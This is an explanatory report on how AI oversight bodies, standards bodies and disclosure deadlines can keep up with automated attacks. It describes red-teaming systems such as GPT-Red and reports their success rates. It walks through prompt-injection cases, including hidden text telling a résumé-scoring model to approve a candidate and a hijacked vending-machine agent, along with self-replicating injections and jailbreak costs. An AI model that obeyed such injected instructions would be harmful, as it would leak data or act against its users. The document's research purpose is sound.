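# How AI oversight bodies can keep pace with automated attacks

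## What does it mean for oversight to keep pace with attacks?

An oversight body keeps pace with attacks if it has a sound measure in force before an attack has done much damage. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means setting limits on AI systems and making sure that the people who build and use them keep to those limits. Standards bodies, committees inside AI companies and government regulators share this work. Much of it concerns safeguards, which are measures against the misuse or failure of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it and restricting access. Attackers look for ways around safeguards, as do researchers who hope to find the gaps first. Both groups can now leave much of the search to AI models, which work faster than most committees can meet or most agencies can draft rules.

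### Attacks and attack classes

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it for AI as a structured testing effort that looks for flaws, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Manual red-teaming is slow. It takes skilled people and long planning, and human testers are inconsistent and miss things (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*). The cost also limits how often an organisation can repeat the exercise, which matters because each change to a system can open new gaps.

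Automated red-teaming uses software, now mostly AI models, to search for attacks that work. The software tries an input on the target, checks the result and tries again, much as a person would, but many copies can run at once. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI researchers trained specifically to attack the company's other models, so that those models could learn to resist. Attackers could also use the general method.

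Two kinds of attack on AI models come up throughout the subject. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving help with a biological or chemical weapon. The person typing is the attacker. In a prompt injection the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and so diverts it from its user's task. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter did nothing wrong and may never see the text. (Vassilev and colleagues call this form "indirect", and also recognise a direct form in which the user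 supplies the overriding instructions.)

The remaining basic terms come from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and when users install it.

Whether oversight is keeping pace depends greatly on whether one counts attacks or attack classes. An attack class is a family of attacks that work for the same reason, and an attack is one working example. Software engineers have long made a similar distinction. The US non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware faults, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* separates a weakness, the underlying condition, from a vulnerability, an instance of that condition in a specific product. One weakness can be the root cause of many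 vulnerabilities in many products. For AI models, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts the known methods into seven types, each with its own underlying mechanism.

Blocking one example of an attack usually achieves little. David C warns against filters that look for known malicious phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same attack. A fix for the whole class of attacks is far more useful, where one exists. Programmers found one for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. They learned to write queries so that the database never treats typed text as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, because a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data and only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. He advises designers to limit what a model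 can do when an attack succeeds.

The number of working attacks can grow without limit while the number of attack classes grows slowly. An oversight body that rules on classes rather than individual attacks has fewer decisions to make, but each is harder, and sorting attacks into classes takes judgement. Some attacks, for example, fit several of the types in *SoK*, which files each under its dominant mechanism.

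### Who decides, and for whom

A standards body writes down agreed terms, test methods and good practice. NIST does this for the United States, but most of what it publishes is not binding. Vassilev and colleagues say that their NIST guidance is voluntary and lacks the force of law. Another authority has to make a standard binding. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, another NIST publication, that the US Secretary of Commerce can make certain standards mandatory for federal agencies, while private organisations remain free to ignore the guide. A contract or statute can also require compliance. So even if a standards body updates its text quickly, it may be some time before anyone changes what they do.

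An internal review board is a committee inside a developer or research institution that decides whether a model, test or study may go ahead. Similar, older boards approve studies on people and animals. An internal board has no authority outside its organisation, but one with the power to hold a release can do so the same afternoon. It also has to delay work that its own employer wants finished.

Regulators are public bodies that make and enforce rules under powers from a legislature. Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011, edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert) describes their task as developing the principles in a statute into rules for the parties it covers. A regulator can therefore bind companies without their consent. But it can't go beyond its statute, so it may have no power to act on a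 problem the statute doesn't cover.

### The five steps of a response

Any institution's response has five steps: detect, verify, decide, act and check. Software security has two comparable models. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, follows a flaw from discovery to the installation of a remedy. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the process from the perspective of an organisation that runs the software and has to protect itself. The two models correspond to the five steps roughly as follows.

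| Step | What happens | CERT/CC | Souppaya and Scarfone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone finds the attack and the institution hears of it | Discovery, reporting | Know of new vulnerabilities |
| Verify | The institution confirms that the attack works and judges how serious it is | Validation | Plan: assess the risk |
| Decide | It chooses a measure and sets its urgency | Prioritisation | Plan: choose the response |
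| Act | The measure comes into force | Remediation, public awareness, deployment | Execute: prepare and implement |
| Check | Someone confirms that the measure works and stays in place | No separate phase | Execute: confirm and monitor |

Different people often carry out different steps. In CERT/CC's account, a finder discovers the flaw, a vendor prepares the patch and a deployer installs it, sometimes with a coordinator between them. AI oversight has the same handovers, since a regulator may make a decision that the developer has to carry out. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the developer cannot recall or update every copy, so even a prompt and correct decision may have little effect.

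Verification can be harder than it sounds. The usual measure of an attack on an AI model is its success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Srivastava and colleagues caution that this rate may differ from one test session to the next, and suggest running the test several times to get a usable estimate. The final check, after a fix is in place, is easy to neglect. Souppaya and Scarfone say organisations should keep monitoring after installing a patch, because a user may remove it or a backup may restore the old version. A comparable failure in AI would be a new filter that blocks the reported wording of an attack but lets a paraphrase through.

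Response time runs from when an institution learns of an attack to when it has a measure in force, including the time spent verifying, deciding and acting. The exposure window is the period when attackers have the attack and nobody has protection in place, and it is often longer. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak on 1 March, the developer hears of it on 20 March and a working filter goes live on 30 March. The response time is ten days and the exposure window is 29. Even an instant response would have left 19 days of exposure, because the developer had not detected the jailbreak sooner.

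### Slow cases and too many cases

An institution can fall behind because each case takes too long, or because it receives more cases than its handling capacity, the number it can settle in a given period. The two problems look alike from outside, because in both, people submit reports and see no result.

Suppose an institution receives 50 reports a week and its staff can settle 40. The backlog grows by 10 reports a week and reaches 520 after a year. If reports are handled in order, one that arrives then has to wait 13 weeks for the staff to clear the backlog, even though the staff are no slower and each report takes no more work than in the first week.

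In general, if *a* reports arrive each week and the institution can settle *c*, with *a* larger than *c*, then after *t* weeks

backlog = (*a* − *c*) × *t*

wait for a new report = (*a* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c*

If arrivals instead double to 100 a week from the start of the year, the weekly surplus rises from 10 to 60. After a year the backlog is 3,120 reports, and a new report waits 78 weeks. Doubling the reports makes the backlog six times as large because the staff still settle only 40 a week, so every additional report is added to the backlog. An institution running close to its limit can therefore go from a minor backlog to collapse after an increase in volume that would not look dramatic on a chart.

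Infrequent meetings and long queues need different remedies. If a board meets every four weeks, a report that arrives at a random moment waits two weeks on average for the next meeting. Weekly meetings would cut that to half a week, which is a real gain for a board with few cases. For the institution with 520 cases in the queue, they would save only a week and a half of a wait of more than 13 weeks, provided the members put in the same total hours as before. Hiring more staff can clear the queue, but each report still waits for the monthly meeting.

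Hiring enough staff to raise capacity from 40 to 50 reports a week, with arrivals back at 50, only holds the backlog at 520, and the wait is still more than ten weeks. Clearing the backlog within a year takes a capacity of 60 a week. The institution can instead reduce the number of reports that need a fresh decision. Suppose that 15 of the 50 are variants of attack classes on which it has already ruled, and that someone can match them to the earlier rulings with almost no work. The staff, who can settle 40 reports a week, then have only 35 new ones to decide, so the backlog shrinks by five a week. A doubling of arrivals is also manageable if the additional fifty are variants of known classes that only need filing, but fifty new classes would overwhelm almost any institution.

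Sorting reports by urgency is also worthwhile, but it only changes which ones wait. The arithmetic also understates delays, because it assumes a steady flow of equal cases. Real reports come in bursts, so queues form even when capacity matches the average arrival rate.

Souppaya and Scarfone reached much the same conclusion for ordinary software. They write that working out the best response to each new vulnerability separately is "simply not feasible" because organisations lack the time, expertise and tools. They recommend planning in advance so that organisations can decide quickly when a flaw turns up.

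Some measures specifically shorten response time. An interim measure is a temporary, reversible step that an institution takes before it finishes a full review. It can greatly shorten the exposure window, but it saves no work, since someone still has to complete the review and may then have to undo the measure. A circuit breaker, an idea from stock exchanges, automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a set level. Software researchers put pressure on vendors with a disclosure deadline, the number of days between telling a vendor about a flaw and publishing its details. They do this partly because of rediscovery, the chance that a second party will find the same flaw independently, which means that keeping a flaw secret doesn't prevent its misuse for long.

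### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The worry that control comes too late is much older than AI models. Its best-known version is in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society could still control a technology while it is young, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The early ignorance is hard to avoid because many effects appear only after people have deployed a technology widely and built other things on top of it.

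SQL injection followed this course. According to David C, it became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases but few had defences. Better defaults made the attack rare, but only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection as companies put language models into most of their applications.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, stress that he criticised it himself and went on to ask how a technology can be kept controllable. According to Genus and Stirling, his advice includes keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error, and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. This advice suits attacks on AI models rather well. Collingridge was thinking of large commitments that a society lives with for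 decades, but an oversight body faces a new attack every few days. If its measures are reversible, it can learn from a bad measure by the following week.

Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his co-editors took up the other half of the difficulty, which they call the "pacing problem". They claim that science and technology are speeding up while the law that should govern them is not, and Marchant adds that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. One of his examples is an American air-quality statute. Congress tied its deadlines for cleaning up the air to the ozone standard then in force and made no allowance for a new one, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically.

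Of Marchant's remedies, expedited rule-making shortens the response time for each case, while specialised courts and independent bodies with a single subject add handling capacity. Rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions should reduce the number of cases that need a new rule, but they create more argument about what the principles require. Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, do not speed up the response to an emergency, but they do force a review of old rules.

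Askland rejects the compromise of letting the law wait until a product is nearly ready for the public. He argues that officials who follow a technology from early on understand it more easily and can still influence its design before other systems come to depend on it. He also grants that early rules may make a new technology conform to conventions that are about to become obsolete.

### What deliberation is for

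Speed can't be an oversight body's only aim, because the best body would then be one that blocked everything on the first report. Deliberation takes time because it serves several purposes, the most basic of which is to establish the facts. Askland points out that a sound legal principle gives bad results when the people applying it have misunderstood the situation, and the same is true for any oversight body. Reports of attacks can be mistaken or exaggerated, and some will concern behaviour that harms nobody.

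Hasty measures also cause damage. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the trade-off for patches. Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk of breaking something, and the patch can even open a new security hole while closing the old one. Testing it first lowers that risk but gives attackers longer, and may still miss the fault. With AI models, the more common error is probably a filter that is too broad and blocks legitimate questions. But until an organisation responds to a vulnerability, it is accepting the risk, whether or not anyone meant to.

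Oversight also has to consider the people a decision affects. Askland thinks that specialists working intensely on one problem lose sight of its wider effects. For example, a security team that shuts off a feature may not know who relied on it. Askland also thinks that regular contact with outsiders improves the work and makes a public backlash less likely. But Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement on new technologies is often marginal, while the important commitments are made elsewhere.

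Legitimacy is the hardest of these to establish quickly. Askland recalls that in 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that judges revise outdated statutes. Calabresi thought administrative agencies were unsuited to this because they lacked a sufficient democratic basis, would not update the statutes often enough, and were vulnerable to capture by the companies they regulated. Askland sees the proposal's appeal but doubts that the public would accept judges having this power, and in most civil-law countries it would conflict with the judge's role.

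## How fast do automated systems find new attacks?

An automated system can produce hundreds of working attacks against a poorly defended AI model in an afternoon, and finding a reliable one can cost less than $100. The same kind of search has found none against the best-defended models. In some ordinary software programs, one well-known research team now finds about as many flaws in a week as it used to find in a year. Nearly all of these are new examples of known attack classes, which helps oversight bodies that rule on classes rather than single attacks.

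### GPT-Red and the models it trained against

Wallace and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker. They used self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models practised against each other and improved together. In each round, a defender did an ordinary job, such as searching the web or editing code, while the attacker pursued a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. The attacker could alter one thing the defender would read, such as a search result, and could test drafts before submitting a final version. The attacker earned a reward if the final version achieved the goal, and the defender earned one if it resisted and still finished its job. Automatic checks threw out attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing something no real attacker could reach.

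In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses pushed it to look for the weak point of whichever model it faced. The researchers started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the company uses on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for a production model. They call this run the largest documented safety training run.

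In the post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a late 2025 contest in writing prompt injections. The target in each scenario was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on any of them. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, found that people still beat automated methods. In the later GPT-Red experiments, GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red, which had also been trained for the task, did best. These results suggest that general progress had already made AI models about as good as people at writing attacks, and that practice against a live target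 then made them much better.

This result calls for caution because OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on its own replica of the contest. In training, GPT-Red sometimes saw everything the target did after each attempt, which an outsider often would not. The 84% figure also measures success and gives little information about speed. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

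GPT-Red outperformed the untrained GPT-5.5 mainly on hard targets. The researchers gave both models ten tasks that involved getting a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software by itself) to leak data. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The stakes were low, but attacks that worked in the simulation also worked on a system in daily use.

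OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts then succeeded against the new model, even without the extra protections in OpenAI's products. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 84%, which counts scenarios rather than attempts. All the human-written attacks from the contest failed. GPT-Red also tried direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user, and 0.05% of them succeeded, according to OpenAI's post.

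That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. The researchers also tested it on scenarios and classes of attack they had kept out of its training, which better indicate how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. Its success rate in resisting these ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The tests were deliberately hard, using attacks that had worked before, but they show that a model can fail to resist a large share of unfamiliar attacks even if it resists nearly all those from a familiar attacker.

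### Hours and dollars

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, so the evidence on jailbreaks comes mostly from elsewhere. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a tool made by their company, Dreadnode. An operator tells an AI agent in plain English what to test, and the agent chooses the attack methods, runs them and scores the results. In their case study, the agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, in about three hours. The attacks were aimed at 68 harmful goals and involved 7,727 separate tries, or more than 40 a minute.

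The paper reports a success rate of about 85%, which matches the 573 "findings" that the tool recorded in 674 attacks. That rate is too high. By the tool's own classification, the model complied fully in 401 attacks (59.5%), complied partly in 20, and refused in the other 253, so at least 152 of the findings must have come from attacks that the model refused.

Even 401 full jailbreaks in three hours is more than two a minute. An institution that settles 40 reports a week would need ten weeks to handle them one at a time. But the agent used only three attack methods, all already published, along with a few standard ways of disguising a request, so the 401 jailbreaks could be sorted by method into three groups.

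Dheekonda and colleagues say that their tool cuts the work from weeks to hours. But they did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts under controlled conditions, and they expect a full assessment with all their methods to take days. Llama Scout was also an easy target, since even undisguised attacks succeeded 80% of the time by the tool's generous measure.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to break better-known models. The researchers, who work with the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested the flagship models of four developers in the summer of 2026. The test requests were for help with chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources, and used software to combine them at random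 into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand from the same building blocks.

A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per field, then on 24 new ones, and dropped it for any field where it failed more than half the time.

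| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On these counts, an attacker who picked at random would have to test about 16 candidates to find one that worked on Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok at $24 in its weakest field, cyberattacks. When no candidate works, as with the other two models, the results give only a likely upper limit on how common working candidates are, and therefore a likely minimum cost. The true cost could be far above $14,000, or the method might never succeed.

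The dollar figures assume an attacker who has no skill but already has FAR.AI's software. They are meant for comparing how hard the models are to break, not as market prices. When one expert chose which known pieces to combine, 77% of the candidates worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and less than 2%.

The zeros in the table also do not prove that the two strongest models are safe. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to the target's replies, as GPT-Red does, because running them on so many candidates would have cost too much. Such methods tend to do better against strong defences. Developers can afford far longer searches on their own models. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours,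 or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed price of a dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, which is more than 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000.

New versions of a model aren't always safer. Ten of an expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5. A test result therefore goes out of date when the developer releases the next version.

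### Errors by automated judges

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so an AI model usually decides whether an attack worked. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 600 replies. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. It missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology.

The effect of a 2.3% false-alarm rate depends on how often attacks work. Suppose someone makes 10,000 attempts on a well-defended model and 1% succeed. With these error rates, the judge would catch 76 of the 100 successes and wrongly flag about 228 of the 9,900 failures, so three out of four flagged attacks would be false alarms. If half the attempts succeeded, only about 3% of flagged attacks would be false alarms. An oversight body that receives automated reports about a well-defended model should therefore expect most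 of them to be wrong unless someone has rechecked them.

False alarms are unlikely to have inflated FAR.AI's counts much, because a candidate had to succeed on most of 72 requests. Missed successes are a bigger concern. If the judge's misses were spread evenly across replies, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely over the threshold. The misses probably cluster in borderline replies, but the counts for the two weaker models are still likely to be too low.

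Dreadnode's case study is less protected against grading errors, because the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can rate results as more serious than they are, and their tool lets a person overrule the verdict. When OpenAI replayed the human-written contest attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a human reviewer found to be a grading error.

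### Flaws in ordinary software

Records of software flaws go back further, and the counts rose steeply in 2026. Some of the best evidence comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products. Silvanovich reports in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in certain targets where it once found a few a year, and she attributes the increase to large language models. Invalid reports can't account for much of the rise, because the team reports only flaws with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect on security. But a highly skilled team chose these targets, and software in general may not show the same increase.

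*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports a broader count by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers: 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. From January through August, attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds.

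Known exploitation is still rare. More than 25,000 flaws were disclosed in January, July and August alone, so attackers are known to have exploited far fewer than one in a hundred. Google's researchers also think that attackers used AI mostly to turn published flaws into working exploits faster, and less to find new flaws. The number of disclosures therefore strains the people who sort and fix flaws more than the number of attacks would suggest.

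Counts of reports are less reliable than counts of disclosures, because a report may be wrong. Reported vulnerabilities on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, rose fourfold in early 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of people reporting more than doubled, so the average reporter sent in at most about twice as many reports. No one sent in more than about 3% of the total. AI seems to have brought many new people into the search and made each person faster.

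Many of the new reports are worthless. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The pause covers only part of the programme. Google had already complained in March about reports of minor problems and of flaws that an AI model had made up, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Google has more money and engineers than nearly any oversight body, but it still couldn't keep up, because a person has to spend time checking each false report and almost no human time is needed to produce one.

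### New examples, new combinations and new classes

The evidence so far shows that machines can produce new examples of known attacks in enormous numbers. GPT-Red, Dreadnode's agent and FAR.AI's random search all did this, and most of the thousands of software flaws disclosed each month are probably familiar mistakes in new places. These cases are the easiest for an oversight body to prepare for.

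There is also good evidence that machines succeed by recombining known methods. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and a random sample of 1,000 was enough to break two leading models. An expert's guidance made the attacks stronger, but they exploited the same weak points that random search had already exposed. Timm and colleagues found that the success rates of the expert and of random search rose and fell together across the five fields and the two weaker models, with a correlation of 0.93 (the maximum is 1). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that every weakness in the test belongs to a known class for which defences exist.

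Combinations are harder to handle than simple repeats. A developer may block each component separately and still miss two used together, and a combination could fall under two earlier rulings that call for different measures.

FAR.AI's test could hardly have revealed a new class of attack, because the researchers supplied the building blocks and nearly all of them were already public. Dreadnode's agent had a similar limit, since it picked from a fixed catalogue. GPT-Red had no such catalogue, and it produced the one clear case of a new class. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-Red's researchers told MIT Technology Review that an early version found a class of direct prompt injection they had never seen. GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks only 5.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6, after training on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted them 95.9% of the time.

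But Wallace and colleagues note that outside researchers found the same class of attack at about the same time. The automated system was therefore at most slightly ahead of people. The attack is also a form of prompt injection, so someone who uses broader categories might call it a variant rather than a new class.

Another possible case is from September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one AI agent to another (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). OpenAI compared them to a computer worm and saw no effects outside its simulations. Prompt injection and worms were both already known, but an oversight body might still need a new ruling, because a measure that limits the damage from one compromised agent may not stop the attack from spreading to others.

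For ordinary software, the evidence suggests that AI is changing the mix of flaws being found. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's analysis that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. That makes the average flaw more dangerous, but programmers have dealt with this kind of danger for decades.

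One clear case and one arguable case are too few to estimate how often machines will find new classes of attack. The rate may well rise. In GPT-Red's training, simple attacks appeared early and some of the more complex classes emerged only later, which suggests that longer training could turn up more. But GPT-Red could alter only what the researchers let it alter, in pursuit of goals they had chosen, and it earned no reward for attacks that depended on anything else. Finding a class outside those limits still requires someone to think of changing the training rules.

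## What does vulnerability disclosure teach about deadlines?

Security researchers have no legal power over the companies whose software they test, but they get many of those companies to fix flaws faster by announcing a date on which they will publish the details, whether or not a fix is ready. The right deadline depends largely on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. In 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that AI models were making this happen sooner, and in November they announced much shorter deadlines.

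### How disclosure got its deadlines

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software has to decide whom to tell. In the 1990s, supporters of "full disclosure" told everyone at once, often through mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that vendors ignored private reports and that users needed the details to protect themselves. Vendors objected that attackers read the same lists and could exploit the flaw before anyone had written a fix.

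Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports a flaw privately and waits while the vendor confirms and fixes it. The finder then publishes the technical details, which help other defenders check their own systems. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls a private report a "head start" because it gives maintainers time to check the problem and choose a response.

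Originally, the vendor also chose when the details of a flaw became public. Google's researchers worked this way for more than ten years before the company set up Project Zero. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and that vendors never fixed some of the flaws.

With a disclosure deadline, the vendor no longer decides when a flaw becomes public. CERT/CC introduced one in 2000, and normally publishes a flaw 45 days after hearing of it, even if no patch exists. Project Zero, which started in 2014, chose 90 days. Google (2015) called this "middle-of-the-road" and thought it suited the state of the industry. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120 days. These deadlines were based mostly on what vendors could manage, since there was little research on how much danger each extra week of secrecy involved.

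Project Zero soon clashed with vendors that missed the deadline. After it published details of flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a fix, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In 2020 the team tried publishing every flaw on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it weeks earlier. The team hoped vendors would release patches sooner, so users could install them before the details came out.

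Willis (2021), a member of the team, reports that the experiment did not noticeably speed up patches. Vendors also still worried about users who had not installed the patches. From 2021 the team therefore gave vendors 90 days to release a fix and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 days to install it. Willis thought these periods would probably drop to 84 and 28 days in 2022, with further cuts to follow, but the team kept them at 90 and 30 until November 2026.

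### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

The main academic evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. It estimated that publishing a flaw makes the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any one day, it takes about ten weeks for the chance that the patch is out to reach 50%. At 2.5% a day, it takes about four weeks.

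A later analysis of the same data casts some doubt on this. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post, found that vendors had patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. Its author suspected that people were reporting the most dangerous flaws privately, adjusted for severity, and concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch. But in the type of statistical model the author used, a positive coefficient means an earlier patch, so the result seems to show that private reports led to faster patches. The model also fits the data poorly. Arora and colleagues confirmed their finding on a second set of records, so it may well be right, but the data in the blog post cover only 2001 to 2003. Arora and colleagues also studied what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to work through the threat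 of publication.

Project Zero's records are better evidence on the threat of publication. Schoen (2022) reports that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws the team reported in 2019, and 52 days for those it reported in 2021. A few years earlier, the average had been about 80. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that vendors had fixed or were still working on. It had published only 95 of them before a patch was available.

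The improvement was uneven. Apple's average fell from 71 days to 64 and Microsoft's from 85 to 76, while Google's rose from 49 to 53. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from a mixed group of other vendors, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that the team may have looked at different products, and the data also lack a comparison group without a deadline. Still, over seven years one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product, and Project Zero says the policy led another to double the frequency of its security updates.

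Some of this speed may have come from delaying fixes for other bugs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines. The fix times therefore probably overstate how much safer users became overall, even if the deadlines made vendors faster.

Schoen also found that developers often took less time to write a fix than to release it. For 75 flaws in the open-source code of three web browsers, developers took an average of nine days to publish a fix in the code and another 37 to release it to users. For WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, the second stage took 61 days. Anyone who read the public code during those weeks could work out the flaw.

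Microsoft and Apple accounted for 22 of the 34 fixes that needed the grace period, and Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update schedule made deadlines harder to meet. An oversight board that meets monthly would have the same difficulty with a 30-day deadline.

### Rediscovery and the length of a deadline

If only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw, users lose little by waiting for a careful fix. If an attacker has also found it, every day of waiting leaves them exposed. The right length for a deadline therefore depends on the chance of rediscovery, which a simple formula relates to time:

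P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

Here P is the chance that at least one other party finds the flaw within the given time, the rate is the average number of such finds per month, and exp is the exponential function. The formula assumes the rate stays constant and people search independently.

Suppose a flaw has a 20% chance of being rediscovered within 30 days. At a constant rate, the chance rises to 36% over 60 days and 49% over 90. A vendor that fixes the flaw in 30 days instead of 90 therefore reduces the risk of rediscovery before the fix by 29 percentage points. But if the chance of rediscovery is only 6% a year, the same speedup reduces the risk from about 1.5% to 0.5%, which hardly justifies rushing a fix.

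The lower figure is close to what Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2017. They put the share of flaws that other people rediscovered within a year at about 6%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They also found that a flaw unknown to the public stayed that way for an average of 6.9 years, according to the security company Flashpoint.

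Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher estimate. They searched the records of more than 2,600 flaws for those that two different parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for its Android operating system. An earlier version of the paper gave a rate of 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then found that some of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's testing software or repeat reports by one person, so they rechecked the Chrome and Firefox records and lowered the estimates. Neither their figures nor RAND's could include attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet, so the true rates were probably higher.

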